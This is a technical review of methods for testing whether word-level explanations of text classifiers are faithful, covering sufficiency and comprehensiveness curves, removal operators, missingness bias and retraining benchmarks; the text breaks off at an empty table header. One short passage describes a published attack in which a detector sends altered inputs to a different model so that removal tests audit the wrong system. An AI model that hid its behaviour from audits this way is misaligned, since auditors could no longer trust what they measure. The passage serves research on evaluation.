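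A third example pairs a sentence about a man who "sits" on a couch with one where he is "laying" down on it. The human rationale was those two verbs, with a comprehensiveness of 0.999 and a sufficiency of 0.998. The paper classes this as a failure of the metric, because the verbs should be enough to settle the question and the model hadn't learned that. This seems wrong if the aim is to measure faithfulness, because the sufficiency score correctly reflects that the model needed more than the two verbs, unless the model was merely confused by receiving two words on their own.

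The fourth example is more likely to show a fault in the metric. The empty rationale for a harmless comment had a nearly perfect sufficiency of 0.029, because the classifier predicts "no attack" when it receives no text. The paper's correction for such defaults is covered under baselines and normalisation.

RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, was generally the most accurate of the four models. Yet on five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler classifiers. The rationales' comprehensiveness was higher for the stronger models. Changing the model can therefore improve one score and worsen the other, even when the highlighted words stay the same.

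The paper's "fidelity curves", which track both scores as words leave the rationale in random order, help to show why a rationale scores as it does. They describe the contents of a single rationale and don't test a ranking. The paper reads the two curves together:

| Contents of the rationale | Support from the words still highlighted | Damage from deleting the words still highlighted |
|---|---|---|
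| Concise: each word contributes separately | Falls fast | Falls fast |
| Redundant: words duplicate each other | Falls slowly | Falls fast |
| Padded: many words are irrelevant | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |
| Interdependent: words work only together | Falls fast | Falls slowly |

The two short reviews fit this scheme. If one word is dropped from the rationale "awful, terrible", the remaining word still fully supports the prediction, but deleting it no longer affects the prediction because the dropped word is back in the rest of the text. If one word is dropped from "not, good", the remaining word doesn't support the prediction on its own, but deleting it still breaks the phrase and affects the prediction as much as deleting both words would.

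Among the six datasets, human rationales for film reviews, short sentiment snippets and personal attacks showed the redundant pattern, which makes sense because angry reviewers tend to complain more than once. Rationales for e-SNLI's sentence pairs and for MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, looked interdependent. For MultiRC, annotators had to mark several sentences that answer a question only in combination. Both curves fell fast for FEVER, the fact-checking dataset. The paper's discussion calls this irrelevance, but its own scheme classifies that pattern as conciseness.

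### Controlling the length

A rationale that highlights the entire text passes both tests, so neither score means much unless rationale length is controlled. Padding a rationale with just a few words helps too. In both small reviews, adding the second word fixed the bad score and left the good one unchanged. If adding words to the input never lowers the model's output, adding words to a rationale never worsens its score on either test.

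In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) built two rationales for each post in a hate-speech dataset with several annotators per post. One contained every word that any annotator had highlighted, and the other contained only the words that all of them had highlighted. The first had better sufficiency for all four of their models, which they take as a sign that disputed words carry useful information. That may be right, but the first rationale always contains the second, so one would expect it to do better just because it is longer. Adding random words to the shorter rationale until the two are the same length would help to separate these explanations.

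The simplest control is to give every method the same number or share of words. A fixed share is too generous for some texts and too strict for others, so it helps to plot a range of sizes. Another approach is to set a maximum size and search for the best set of words within it. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) formalises this for models in general. A set of features is sufficient, within a tolerance ε, if the average output stays within ε of the original when those features are fixed and the others are filled in at random from a reference distribution. It is necessary if randomising its features brings the average output within ε of the baseline, which is the average output when all features are randomised.

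The paper points out that a small sufficient set need not be necessary, because important features may remain outside it. But a sufficient set and a necessary set must share a feature under two fairly mild conditions, namely that the sufficient set stays sufficient when any other features are added and that the original and baseline outputs are more than 2ε apart. Suppose the sets shared no feature. The features outside the necessary set would then include the whole sufficient set, so keeping only those features would leave the output within ε of the original. By the definition of necessity, it would also leave the output within ε of the baseline, so the original and baseline could be at most 2ε apart. In the "awful" review, the necessary set is both words and either word is sufficient, so each sufficient set overlaps the necessary one.

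To find a set that passes both tests, the paper minimises α times the failure of sufficiency plus (1 − α) times the failure of necessity. With an empty text as the baseline and α set to one half, "awful" has a combined failure of 0.425 and "not" has 0.40. Each two-word rationale has 0, so a limit of two words would recover the right answer in both reviews. However, the user must also justify the choice of α, and an exact search is computationally hard for complex models. The paper's experiments use tabular data and images, not text.

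### Is the disagreement just measurement error?

Shanklin and colleagues reject the view that the curves disagree because both scores are noisy estimates of a single quantity, faithfulness, and that better procedures would bring them into line. They call two criteria *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and input, there are two explanations of the same output that the criteria rank in opposite orders, with no ties.

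Their proof that sufficiency and comprehensiveness meet this definition uses a made-up model with four features, each present or absent. The model's output, rescaled to a probability, is 1.00 when all four are present, and adding a feature never lowers it. One explanation selects features 2 and 3, and another selects 3 and 4.

| Rationale | Output with only the rationale | Output without the rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
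|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The best pair is features 2 and 3 by sufficiency, but 3 and 4 by comprehensiveness. The example stipulates the model's outputs, so noise can't explain the disagreement. A third explanation scores each feature by the exact drop from deleting that feature alone. When features interact, such scores do not guarantee a good pair. Here the top two features are 1 and 2, which do worst on both tests, with a sufficiency of 0.95 and a comprehensiveness of 0.70.

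Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness metric into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness AOPC and sufficiency AOPC both take the mean, but they differ in the first two choices. The researchers rewrite eight published metrics in this form and find that the metrics differ in substantive choices that the general demand for an accurate explanation does not settle.

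One of their arguments against the measurement-error view is weak. It holds that the metrics must define different quantities because each rewritten metric reproduces the original exactly, but an exact formula could also describe the readings of a badly calibrated thermometer, which would still measure temperature poorly. Their stronger argument is that an explanation can be accurate only with respect to a definite claim, and a set of highlighted words doesn't specify one. The highlighting could mean that the prediction depends on the words or that the words are enough for it. The "awful" review shows that one of these claims can be true while the other is false, so better measurement would not make them agree.

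But an invented example can't show how much of the disagreement in practice comes from different claims. The best evidence points to measurement error instead, at least for images. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) ranked eight attribution methods by their MoRF and LeRF curves, which remove the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. When they filled the gaps with a fixed colour, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0. It rose to about 0.6 when they filled each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise.

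They trace much of the original disagreement to the shape of the removed regions. A network given only the locations of the missing pixels identified the object with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. When a fixed colour filled the gaps, one of the four related methods they plotted ranked last for removing relevant pixels and first for removing irrelevant ones. With the better filler, it ranked first in both.

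Some disagreement remained, and Rong and colleagues accept that full agreement may not be desirable, since a method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) goes further, arguing that the inconsistency is inherent because features share information. If the selected pixels are spread across a picture of a ship, the unselected ones still show most of the ship, so removing the selection does little harm to the model's prediction, and keeping only the selection also preserves the prediction well. If the selection covers one region completely, removing it does great harm, but keeping only that region loses the information in the others. Text can behave like the first case, since removing "awful" from a review may do little harm if the review also contains "terrible".

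These results are compatible. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of filler may be a matter of measurement error in some settings. A practical check is to repeat both tests with a different replacement operator, the rule for what takes a removed token's place. If the disagreement disappears, it probably came from how the tokens were removed. If it persists under several reasonable operators, duplicated or interacting words are the likelier cause, and the user has to decide which claim matters.

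Shanklin and colleagues choose between the curves based on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose. Their case study is the notice that US law requires when a lender refuses credit, which must state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a Shapley method, which averages each factor's effect over all the orders in which the factors could be added.

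Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, though neither has an effect alone. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice that lists only two reasons would give the delinquency and the inquiries. If the record of credit use were wrong, correcting it would remove the entire 4, but the applicant would have no reason to check it because the notice wouldn't mention it.

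The two tests give different results on these numbers. Removing the delinquency and the inquiries lowers the log-odds by 5.5, but removing the delinquency and the credit use lowers them by 7, so the notice that mentions credit use scores higher on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the delinquency and the inquiries preserves 5.5 of the total of 9.5, while keeping only the delinquency and the credit use preserves 3, so the notice that mentions inquiries, which the Shapley method also picks, scores higher on sufficiency. If the notice is supposed to help people find errors, the one that mentions credit use is better.

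The purpose does not determine every choice. If either a short history or heavy use had been enough for the full penalty, correcting only one would have changed nothing, and a test that changed one factor at a time would have shown no effect from either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval line but leaves open how to treat joint effects. Their method makes this choice explicit but does not always determine which option to use.

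### What sufficiency says about training

If a rationale is sufficient, meaning that its few words are enough for the right prediction, then training a model to focus on those words might improve it. Kamp and colleagues tested this on six datasets with human rationales, using four small language models of 110 to 160 million parameters. They measured how well a model could learn to identify the rationale words, and how much a classifier improved when training rewarded it for placing attention on them.

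Neither measure was reliably related to sufficiency. Across datasets, the strongest correlation in the expected direction was −0.49, for BERT, which was far from statistically significant with only six data points. For individual texts, the relationship tended to be the opposite of the one predicted. On the task where attention training had helped BERT most, the trained model's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency scores (the least sufficient rationales) than on the tenth with the lowest. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo but only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

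This may be partly arithmetic. Kamp and colleagues track the probability of the correct label, whereas ERASER tracks that of the predicted label. When a two-class classifier gets a text wrong, the correct label's probability starts below 0.50, so it has less room to fall than when the classifier gets the text right. The largest drops will therefore tend to come from correctly classified texts, whatever the quality of the rationale.

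Their more general point doesn't depend on this result. A high sufficiency score shows that words outside the rationale affected the output, so they propose renaming the score "contextual impact". Those words might be a shortcut the model has learned, in which case the rationale could be excellent training material and still score badly. Training on human rationales sometimes worked. It raised BERT's F1 score for recognising arguments by 14% on unfamiliar topics, compared with 1% on familiar ones. But sufficiency scores predicted poorly when it would work, and Kamp and colleagues advise against using them to decide what to train on.

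### Choosing by purpose

A search for a spurious cue should start with the reservation curve, or with running the model on the suspicious word alone. If an irrelevant word is enough to produce a prediction, the model will probably make mistakes wherever that word appears. A deletion test can miss this when several cues occur together. In the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", deleting one of these words might have changed little while the others remained, so the perturbation test should remove all three together.

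Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, show how useful the distinction can be. They tested six hate-speech classifiers on hateful sentences about women and Muslims, replacing words with generated text instead of deleting them. A word has high sufficiency if the prediction tends to stay the same when the words around it change. For one classifier, "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 0.81 and the terms for women had 0.29. That classifier wrongly flagged as hateful 78% of neutral or positive sentences about Muslims and 2% of those about women.

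The classifier with the lowest necessity for the group terms had a different fault. It reacted to hostile wording and largely ignored the target, so it also flagged 72% of abuse aimed at individuals and 37% of abuse aimed at objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower. A single importance score can hide such differences. SHAP, a popular attribution method based on Shapley values, gave "Muslims" average scores of 0.39 and 0.37 for two classifiers whose error rates on harmless sentences about Muslims were 78% and 22%.

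A word that is enough to produce a prediction on its own may not be enough when other words appear with it. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) therefore holds one feature fixed, varies all the others, and counts how often the prediction changes. The result depends on which alternative inputs are considered realistic, a problem that also arises with generative models.

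When the person receiving the reasons for a decision may correct or change something, the perturbation curve is the right test, because the reasons must be ones that would make a difference. Factors need to be tested in groups as well as singly, or two reasons that back each other up will both drop out. The reservation curve is the right test when an auditor wants to know whether the stated reasons could support the decision by themselves.

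**Comparing attribution methods.** A comparison should include both curves, since no single use favours one curve's claim over the other's. The sizes and replacement operator should be the same for every method, with a random ranking for reference. A method can win on one curve and lose on the other, as attention did against random ranking on e-SNLI, and the result should then be reported as split. Choosing a winner by how reliably each metric scores good explanations above random ones requires a separate test, called diagnosticity.

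The reservation curve is the better choice when the rationale will be used as a shortened input. Low comprehensiveness is not a problem here, because it doesn't matter if the discarded text contains duplicate evidence. It is useful to check accuracy as well, since the model's probability can fall while its predictions improve. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* found that keeping only the human rationale lowered RoBERTa's probability by about 0.15 on average on MultiRC but raised its accuracy. On e-SNLI, the probability fell by about 0.23 on average and accuracy dropped sharply.

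One curve is enough when the user's purpose requires only one claim, provided that the write-up states that claim. Anyone who calls an explanation "faithful" without qualification, or who tracks how explanations change between conditions, should report both. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations across languages, examines models that explain their answers in English when the input is in another language. If the cited evidence becomes more sufficient but less comprehensive, the paper interprets this as a shift towards passages that summarise the input well but that the prediction does not depend on. The reservation curve alone would show this shift as an improvement.

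## How to remove a word, and what each way does to the score

The way a word is removed can change both curves. Suppose a classifier gives the invented review "dull plot but superb acting" a 0.90 probability of being positive. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability to 0.40, a drop of 0.50. If a language model replaces "superb" with "great" instead, the probability might be 0.88, a drop of only 0.02. If it writes "terrible", the probability might be 0.08, a drop of 0.82. The classifier, text and ranking are the same in all three cases.

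### The operators

| Operator | Length and positions | Grammar | What remains of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Text gets shorter, later tokens move up | Usually breaks | Nothing, not even a gap |
| Mask or unknown token | Unchanged | Breaks | A marker where the word stood |
| Padding token | Unchanged | Breaks | A marker, unless the software hides padding from the network |
| Zero vector | Unchanged | Breaks | Usually its position |
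| Blocked attention | Unchanged | Breaks, as far as the other tokens are concerned | A gap in the positions |
| Sampled substitute | Mostly unchanged | Mostly survives | Whatever the context implies about it |
| Fluent rewriting | May change | Survives | Depends on the rewriting model and its instructions |

Deleting a word occasionally leaves a fluent phrase with a different meaning, as when "not good" becomes "good". Deletion also shifts positions and can require retokenizing the text, which is why *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* blocks attention instead.

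How unusual a placeholder is depends on the model. BERT was trained to fill in masked words, but only about 15% of tokens were masked in training, so a text made up mostly of masks is unlike its training data. Autoregressive models, which generate text one token after another, normally have no mask token, and *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports that masking makes them produce degenerate output.

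Padding tokens normally extend short texts to a common length, and the software makes the network ignore them. When padding replaces a word in the middle of a sentence, whether the network ignores it depends on the code. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) still replaces question words with padding to test explanations of models that process both images and text.

A zero vector is not neutral either, since no word has that vector and the later layers still compute something from it. Changing a token also changes how the network distributes attention over the others. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) therefore reports tests both with attention recomputed after the change and with the attention weights fixed at their original values. Fixing the weights isolates the loss of the word's content, but the network never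 runs that way in normal use.

A language model such as BERT can suggest substitutes for the removed word. A researcher can insert the top suggestion or average the classifier's output over several. A larger model can be prompted to write a neutral replacement. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) reports that leaving words out of a prompt often disrupts its grammar and makes the generated text erratic, so one version of its method uses GPT-4o mini to supply neutral words that fit the sentence.

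### One drop, two possible causes

When the probability falls after a removal, the model may have lost evidence it relied on, or it may be responding to the unusual text that remains. The curve shows only the total fall, not how much each cause contributed. Most classifiers learned from whole sentences, so a review with half its words missing is out-of-distribution (unlike the training data), and the model's response to it may be weak evidence of how it handles normal text.

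The problem is easiest to see in images. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a brain scan that a network correctly classified as showing a tumour. Blacking out areas away from the tumour changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A removal test would have counted those areas as evidence for a tumour.

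*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), which named the effect, found that blacked-out pixels pushed predictions towards unrelated classes and made LIME's explanations indistinguishable from random ones. Dropping the image patches from a transformer's input greatly reduced the bias. For text, the closest equivalent is probably blocking attention to the removed tokens, since the remaining tokens keep their positions.

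Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on altered and on intact inputs. If q(c) is the share of altered inputs that the model assigns to class c, and p(c) is the share of intact ones, then:

missingness bias = Σ q(c) × log(q(c) / p(c)), summed over all classes

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels half of the intact reviews negative, but 80% of the altered ones. The bias is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. This check takes little compute and needs no labels, but it misses errors that cancel out across classes. A shift is also not always a fault, because a model with no evidence left still has to predict something, and a default class may be a reasonable choice.

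*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case of the objection, an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2020. A detector checks whether the input has been altered. Intact texts go to the real classifier and altered ones go to an unrelated model, so a removal test measures only the unrelated model. Ju and colleagues think the attack matters little to anyone who can inspect the system's structure. That seems right, but an outside auditor often can't inspect it.

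*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds the objection into its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a specified set of interventions within a tolerance, and those interventions are valid. Masking is valid if the model was trained on masked texts. Most deployed models fail this condition however good the explanation is, which is one reason to retrain or fine-tune them on masked texts.

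This may be too strict. A model's output on a broken text is still its real output, so the deletion test is a direct way to find out what happens when a word is missing. It is harder to infer from that output what the model relied on in the intact text. Comparing the result with random removals of the same size helps because they also break the text, though not necessarily to the same degree.

### Why the reservation curve is more exposed

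Keeping three words of a 20-word review means removing the other 17. The most informative points on the perturbation curve come from nearly complete texts, while those on the reservation curve come from nearly empty ones. The removal sizes used in ERASER make this difference larger.

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how the amount of deletion affects the accuracy of BERT classifiers on film-review sentences, e-SNLI's sentence pairs and MultiRC's reading-comprehension questions. Deleting one token lowered accuracy by 3.5, 4.9 and 1.1 percentage points, respectively. Deleting about half the tokens, as LIME does when it samples altered texts, lowered it by 16.4, 25.7 and 17.9 points. Part of that loss must come from missing evidence, so the figures overstate the harm done by the strangeness of the altered texts alone. Sridhar and colleagues also found that missingness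 bias grows with the share of the input removed.

A strange input doesn't always lower the probability. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same. In a reading-comprehension task, they shortened the question and left the passage intact. When they cut "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The shortened questions averaged 2.3 words. People got an F1 score of 32 on them, compared with 81 on the full questions.

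"Did" would look like an excellent rationale for the question on a reservation curve. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence on inputs outside the training data, but the result also reflects how the model handles ordinary questions. In another example, the question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage gave practice sites for two teams. The procedure removed "Broncos" first because it had the lowest importance in the full question. A high curve for the remaining words would therefore partly reflect the fact that the model gives little weight to the team's name. The procedure also searches for words that preserve the prediction, so rationales chosen in other ways should produce fewer cases this extreme.

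Perturbation curves can also stay high. In *Mitigating the Inconsistency Between Word Saliency and Model Confidence*, Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2022) removed up to 15 words from news articles in order of gradient score. A recurrent network's confidence still clustered above 0.8, much as it did when they removed the lowest-scoring words. They attribute this to the network's internal representations, which they argue hardly change when words are removed. But the curve alone doesn't rule out other explanations: news articles often contain many words that indicate the same topic, and the gradient scores could have been poor.

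### Choosing the operator can choose the winner

Ju and colleagues tested how much the choice of operator affects which attribution method scores best. They trained a BERT classifier on SST-2, a dataset of short film-review passages, and compared leave-one-out with two other methods. Input Marginalization, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the word being scored with words predicted by BERT and averages the results. HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing all the other words with padding.

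One study altered 20% of the words in each text, in order of importance, by either deleting them or replacing them with words sampled from BERT. It summarised the results as an AOPC, where higher is better, and as the area under the probability curve (AUC), where lower is better.

| Test | Leave-one-out | Input Marginalization | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, deletion | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
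| AOPC, BERT's words | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| AUC, deletion | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| AUC, BERT's words | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |

Leave-one-out performs best on both deletion tests, and Input Marginalization performs best on both tests that use BERT's words. In each case, the best-performing method computes its scores with the same kind of alteration that the test applies.

HEDGE comes last throughout, so Ju and colleagues designed a test to suit it, which pads the unimportant words instead of altering the important ones. HEDGE came first on this test, with 0.978 against 0.935 for leave-one-out and 0.928 for Input Marginalization. But the test switches to padding and also keeps the top words instead of removing them, so HEDGE's win may only show that it does better on a reservation-type test.

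Ju and colleagues conclude that a removal score is itself an attribution method. If a test deletes only the top word, the resulting drop is that word's leave-one-out score. The test would then measure how closely two attribution methods agree, not how faithful either is, and they say researchers should not use such tests for quantitative comparisons.

When a test deletes a single word, no ranking can beat leave-one-out with the same operator, because leave-one-out by definition puts the word that causes the largest drop in score first. This is not guaranteed when the test deletes several words, because words interact.

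Their conclusion goes further than the argument supports. A removal score measures how the model's output changes after a specified edit, and an explanation can predict that change well or badly. If an explanation implies that deleting certain words would alter the output, a deletion test checks this directly. It is a mistake, however, to report the result as faithfulness in general without naming the removal operator used.

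### Filling the gaps with BERT

Kim and colleagues had supported Input Marginalization with a deletion metric that replaced each removed word with BERT's top suggestion. When Pham and colleagues repeated the test on SST-2, Input Marginalization again did best, with an AUC of 0.492 compared with 0.507 for leave-one-out by deletion (lower is better). When the metric deleted the words instead, Input Marginalization did worst, with 0.473 compared with 0.424. The reversal was larger on e-SNLI, where Input Marginalization scored 0.282 compared with 0.333 when BERT replaced the words, but 0.391 compared with 0.251 when they were deleted.

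The metric and Input Marginalization both tend to miss the importance of words that BERT can guess from context. When such a word is removed, BERT's top suggestion puts it back, and the metric registers no change. Input Marginalization gives these words almost no importance and ranks them low, which leaves the early removals for words more likely to change the score. Pham and colleagues report that BERT guessed the missing word correctly about 49% of the time on the film reviews, 60% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC.

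The formula shows how severe this is. Write f for the classifier's probability and p(w) for the probability that BERT gives to word w in the gap. Input Marginalization compares f on the original text with this average:

Σ p(w) × f(text with w in the gap), summed over candidate words w

In a sentence about "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Since f lies between 0 and 1, all the other candidates together can move the average by at most 0.0003. "Hot" would therefore get a score near zero even if the classifier relied on nothing else. An explanation is supposed to identify the words this classifier used, so the low score isn't justified by the fact that "hot" adds little information to "air balloons" in English.

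Pham and colleagues then compared Input Marginalization with leave-one-out on four other metrics and found no evidence that Input Marginalization was better. For two of the metrics, they retrained the classifier on SST-2 after deleting or replacing the top words. Only one of six such comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and it favoured leave-one-out. Leave-one-out also generally agreed more with human highlights on all three datasets, though this agreement measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

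The last metric measured whether explanations change when the classifier does. After the researchers randomised the final layer of the SST-2 classifier, leave-one-out scores changed sign 71% of the time, compared with 62% for Input Marginalization. A faithful method's scores should change substantially after such a modification, so the lower rate also counts against Input Marginalization.

Realistic substitutes helped more when many words were missing. Using BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's sampled texts improved LIME slightly but consistently under the retraining tests, although it did not improve agreement with human highlights. This fits the accuracy figures, since deleting one word does little damage for a substitute to repair. It also suggests that filling gaps is more useful for the reservation curve than for the first steps of the perturbation curve.

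### Rewriting the text to change the prediction

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, developed a test for autoregressive models that keeps the text fluent. They trained separate language models, called editors, to fill masked gaps so that the text fits a given label. The test proceeds as follows:

1. The model under test classifies a text, and an attribution method ranks the tokens.
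2. The researchers mask the top 10% of tokens and give the editor the label that came second.
3. The editor fills the gaps, aiming at that label.
4. If the prediction changes, the test stops. Otherwise they mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

A method scores well if the editor needs few tokens to change the prediction. So the test measures how soon a perturbation curve crosses the decision boundary rather than the area over the curve.

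They applied it to Gemma-2b, a small language model, in a version fine-tuned for each task and in a general instruction-following version. To detect strange inputs, they counted how many altered texts the model found less probable than 99% of the original sentences. Unaltered text would exceed this threshold about 1% of the time. For the general version on SST-2, the figures depended heavily on the operator:

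| Operator | Words chosen by gradient norm | Words chosen by erasure | Words chosen by KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors (range of three) | 1.4–8.3% | 1.3–10.9% | 1.7–6.4% |
| Deletion | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Unknown token | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Mask token | 94.8% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Blocked attention | 80.9% | 62.6% | 74.1% |

In the deletion row, removing words chosen by KernelSHAP, an attribution method related to LIME, produced strange text four times as often as removing words chosen by gradient size. This weakens a common defence of removal tests, that the strangeness is the same for every method and so cancels out in a comparison.

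For the fine-tuned version, no operator exceeded 2.3%. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that the altered texts are in-distribution for that model. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to unnatural wording. Their detector uses that model's probabilities, so it may no longer detect the damage.

The rankings of attribution methods support their conclusion better. For the fine-tuned version, the average rank correlation between any two operators was at least 0.74. For the general version, correlations among the three editors were still 0.74 to 0.76, but their correlations with the other operators fell to between 0.48 and 0.57. The agreement among editors shows that the test is stable, but it doesn't prove that the editors are right, since all three were trained on the same task in the same way.

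### What fluent replacement costs

Fluent replacement can put the removed evidence back, as when "great" replaces "superb", or add evidence that was never in the text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's editors add new evidence on purpose. Suppose a review reads "we saw this film on Tuesday and loved it", and a poor explanation highlights "on Tuesday". An editor could produce "we saw this film with low expectations, hated the start and loved it", and the prediction might change. The words "on Tuesday" would then look important, although the classifier never relied on them. The test shows where new words can change the prediction, which is related to, but not the same as, where the old words supported it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor may exploit the predictor's shortcuts, and that generating long texts takes a lot of computation.

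Averaging over substitutes reduces the influence of any single substitute, but the drop for a given classifier still depends on which language model supplies the probabilities. If BERT gave "great" a probability of 0.7 and "terrible" 0.3 in the invented review, the average output would be 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.64, and the drop would be 0.26.

A similar problem affects the reservation curve. If the only word kept is "superb", a language model asked to complete the review will probably write more praise. The classifier then predicts "positive" partly from the added praise, so the rationale looks more sufficient than it is. Drawing substitutes from unrelated texts avoids this, but the result is no longer fluent. Asking the language model for neutral words is a compromise, though the words it supplies may still affect the classifier's prediction.

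### Repeating the curve with another operator

Every operator has some of these problems, so the practical check is to redraw the curves with a different one. The rankings, removal sizes, tracked class and end points should stay fixed so that any change can be traced to the operator. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) similarly advises comparing methods only under identical perturbations.

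The operators should have different weaknesses. Mask and unknown tokens make a poor pair because both replace the word with an uninformative marker, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found a rank correlation of 0.94 between them for the fine-tuned model. Deletion and blocked attention differ more because only deletion moves the remaining tokens. A test with substitutes is worth adding for reservation curves and heavy removal. For each attribution method, at least one operator should differ from the one the method uses to compute its scores, or the test will favour that method.

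Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) followed this advice in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, after their own earlier criticism. They compared their new method with five others on two datasets, removing 10% or 20% of the words by deletion and by padding. The new method came first in seven of the eight tests, and LIME narrowly won the other. This is good evidence that the new method's lead does not depend on which of the two operators is used.

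In the same results, two lower-ranked methods swap order depending on how words are removed. On SST-2, with 10% of words removed, leave-one-out beat a Shapley-based method 34.8 to 31.9 under padding but lost 34.6 to 38.8 under deletion. Averaging each method's two scores would hide this, so it is better to report both scores and leave the two methods unranked.

The sizes of the drops need to be considered separately from how the methods rank. In the SST-2 tests from *Logic Traps*, leave-one-out ranked the words the same way in both cases, but its AOPC was 0.541 when words were deleted and 0.378 when BERT replaced them. Such a gap may arise because deletion produces strange text, because BERT's replacements restore some of the evidence, or both. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for at least two operators and treating the gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation.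 But operators can agree because they share a flaw, so it also helps to measure missingness bias for each one and read a sample of the altered texts.

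## Training the model to accept missing words

Removing words usually gives the model a kind of text that was absent from its training data, whatever replaces them. Another remedy is to train the model on texts with missing words. This can remove much of the distortion, but if this training changes the model, the curve may no longer describe the model that someone wanted to explain.

### Remove and retrain

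Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known version, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and compute importance scores for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further copies of the data with 30, 50, 70 and 90% replaced.
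3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered training set, and measure their accuracy on the test set altered in the same way.
4. Do the same with pixels chosen at random, for comparison.

When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network couldn't use it.

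They also built a dataset with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the answer, and removed the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the worst possible ranking look good, but when they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until they started removing the useful features.

On the real images, three popular attribution methods did worse than random choice. One was integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. According to later work, ROAR itself may be partly responsible for these results. ROAR also gives less detail than an ordinary perturbation curve, because it measures accuracy over a whole dataset and cannot score the explanation of a single text.

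### Why the scores have to be recomputed

ROAR can give a faithful explanation a bad score when a text contains duplicate evidence. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A model might rely only on "great", and a faithful explanation would rank "liked" low. When ROAR masks "great", the retrained model learns to use "liked", and accuracy stays high. A flat curve could therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the text contains duplicate evidence.

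Their remedy, Recursive ROAR, masks 10% of the tokens, retrains the model, and computes new importance scores with the retrained model. It keeps those masks, masks another 10% according to the new scores, and repeats until every token is masked. In the example, the retrained model relies on "liked", so a faithful method now ranks "liked" first and the next round masks it. On the 16-feature dataset, where the four useful features duplicate one another, the recursive version matched the ideal removal order, but plain ROAR did not.

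Madsen and colleagues tested RoBERTa and an older recurrent network with attention on eight datasets. SST and IMDB involve classifying sentiment, and two others require a diagnosis from hospital records of about 2,200 tokens. SNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the three bAbI datasets contain artificial questions whose answers depend on one, two or three sentences of a passage. The table gives results for four of the eight datasets. Each score is the area between the random curve and the explanation's curve, as a percentage of the area for an ideal ranking, so a score of zero means the explanation is no better than random.

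| Dataset | Model | Attention | Gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
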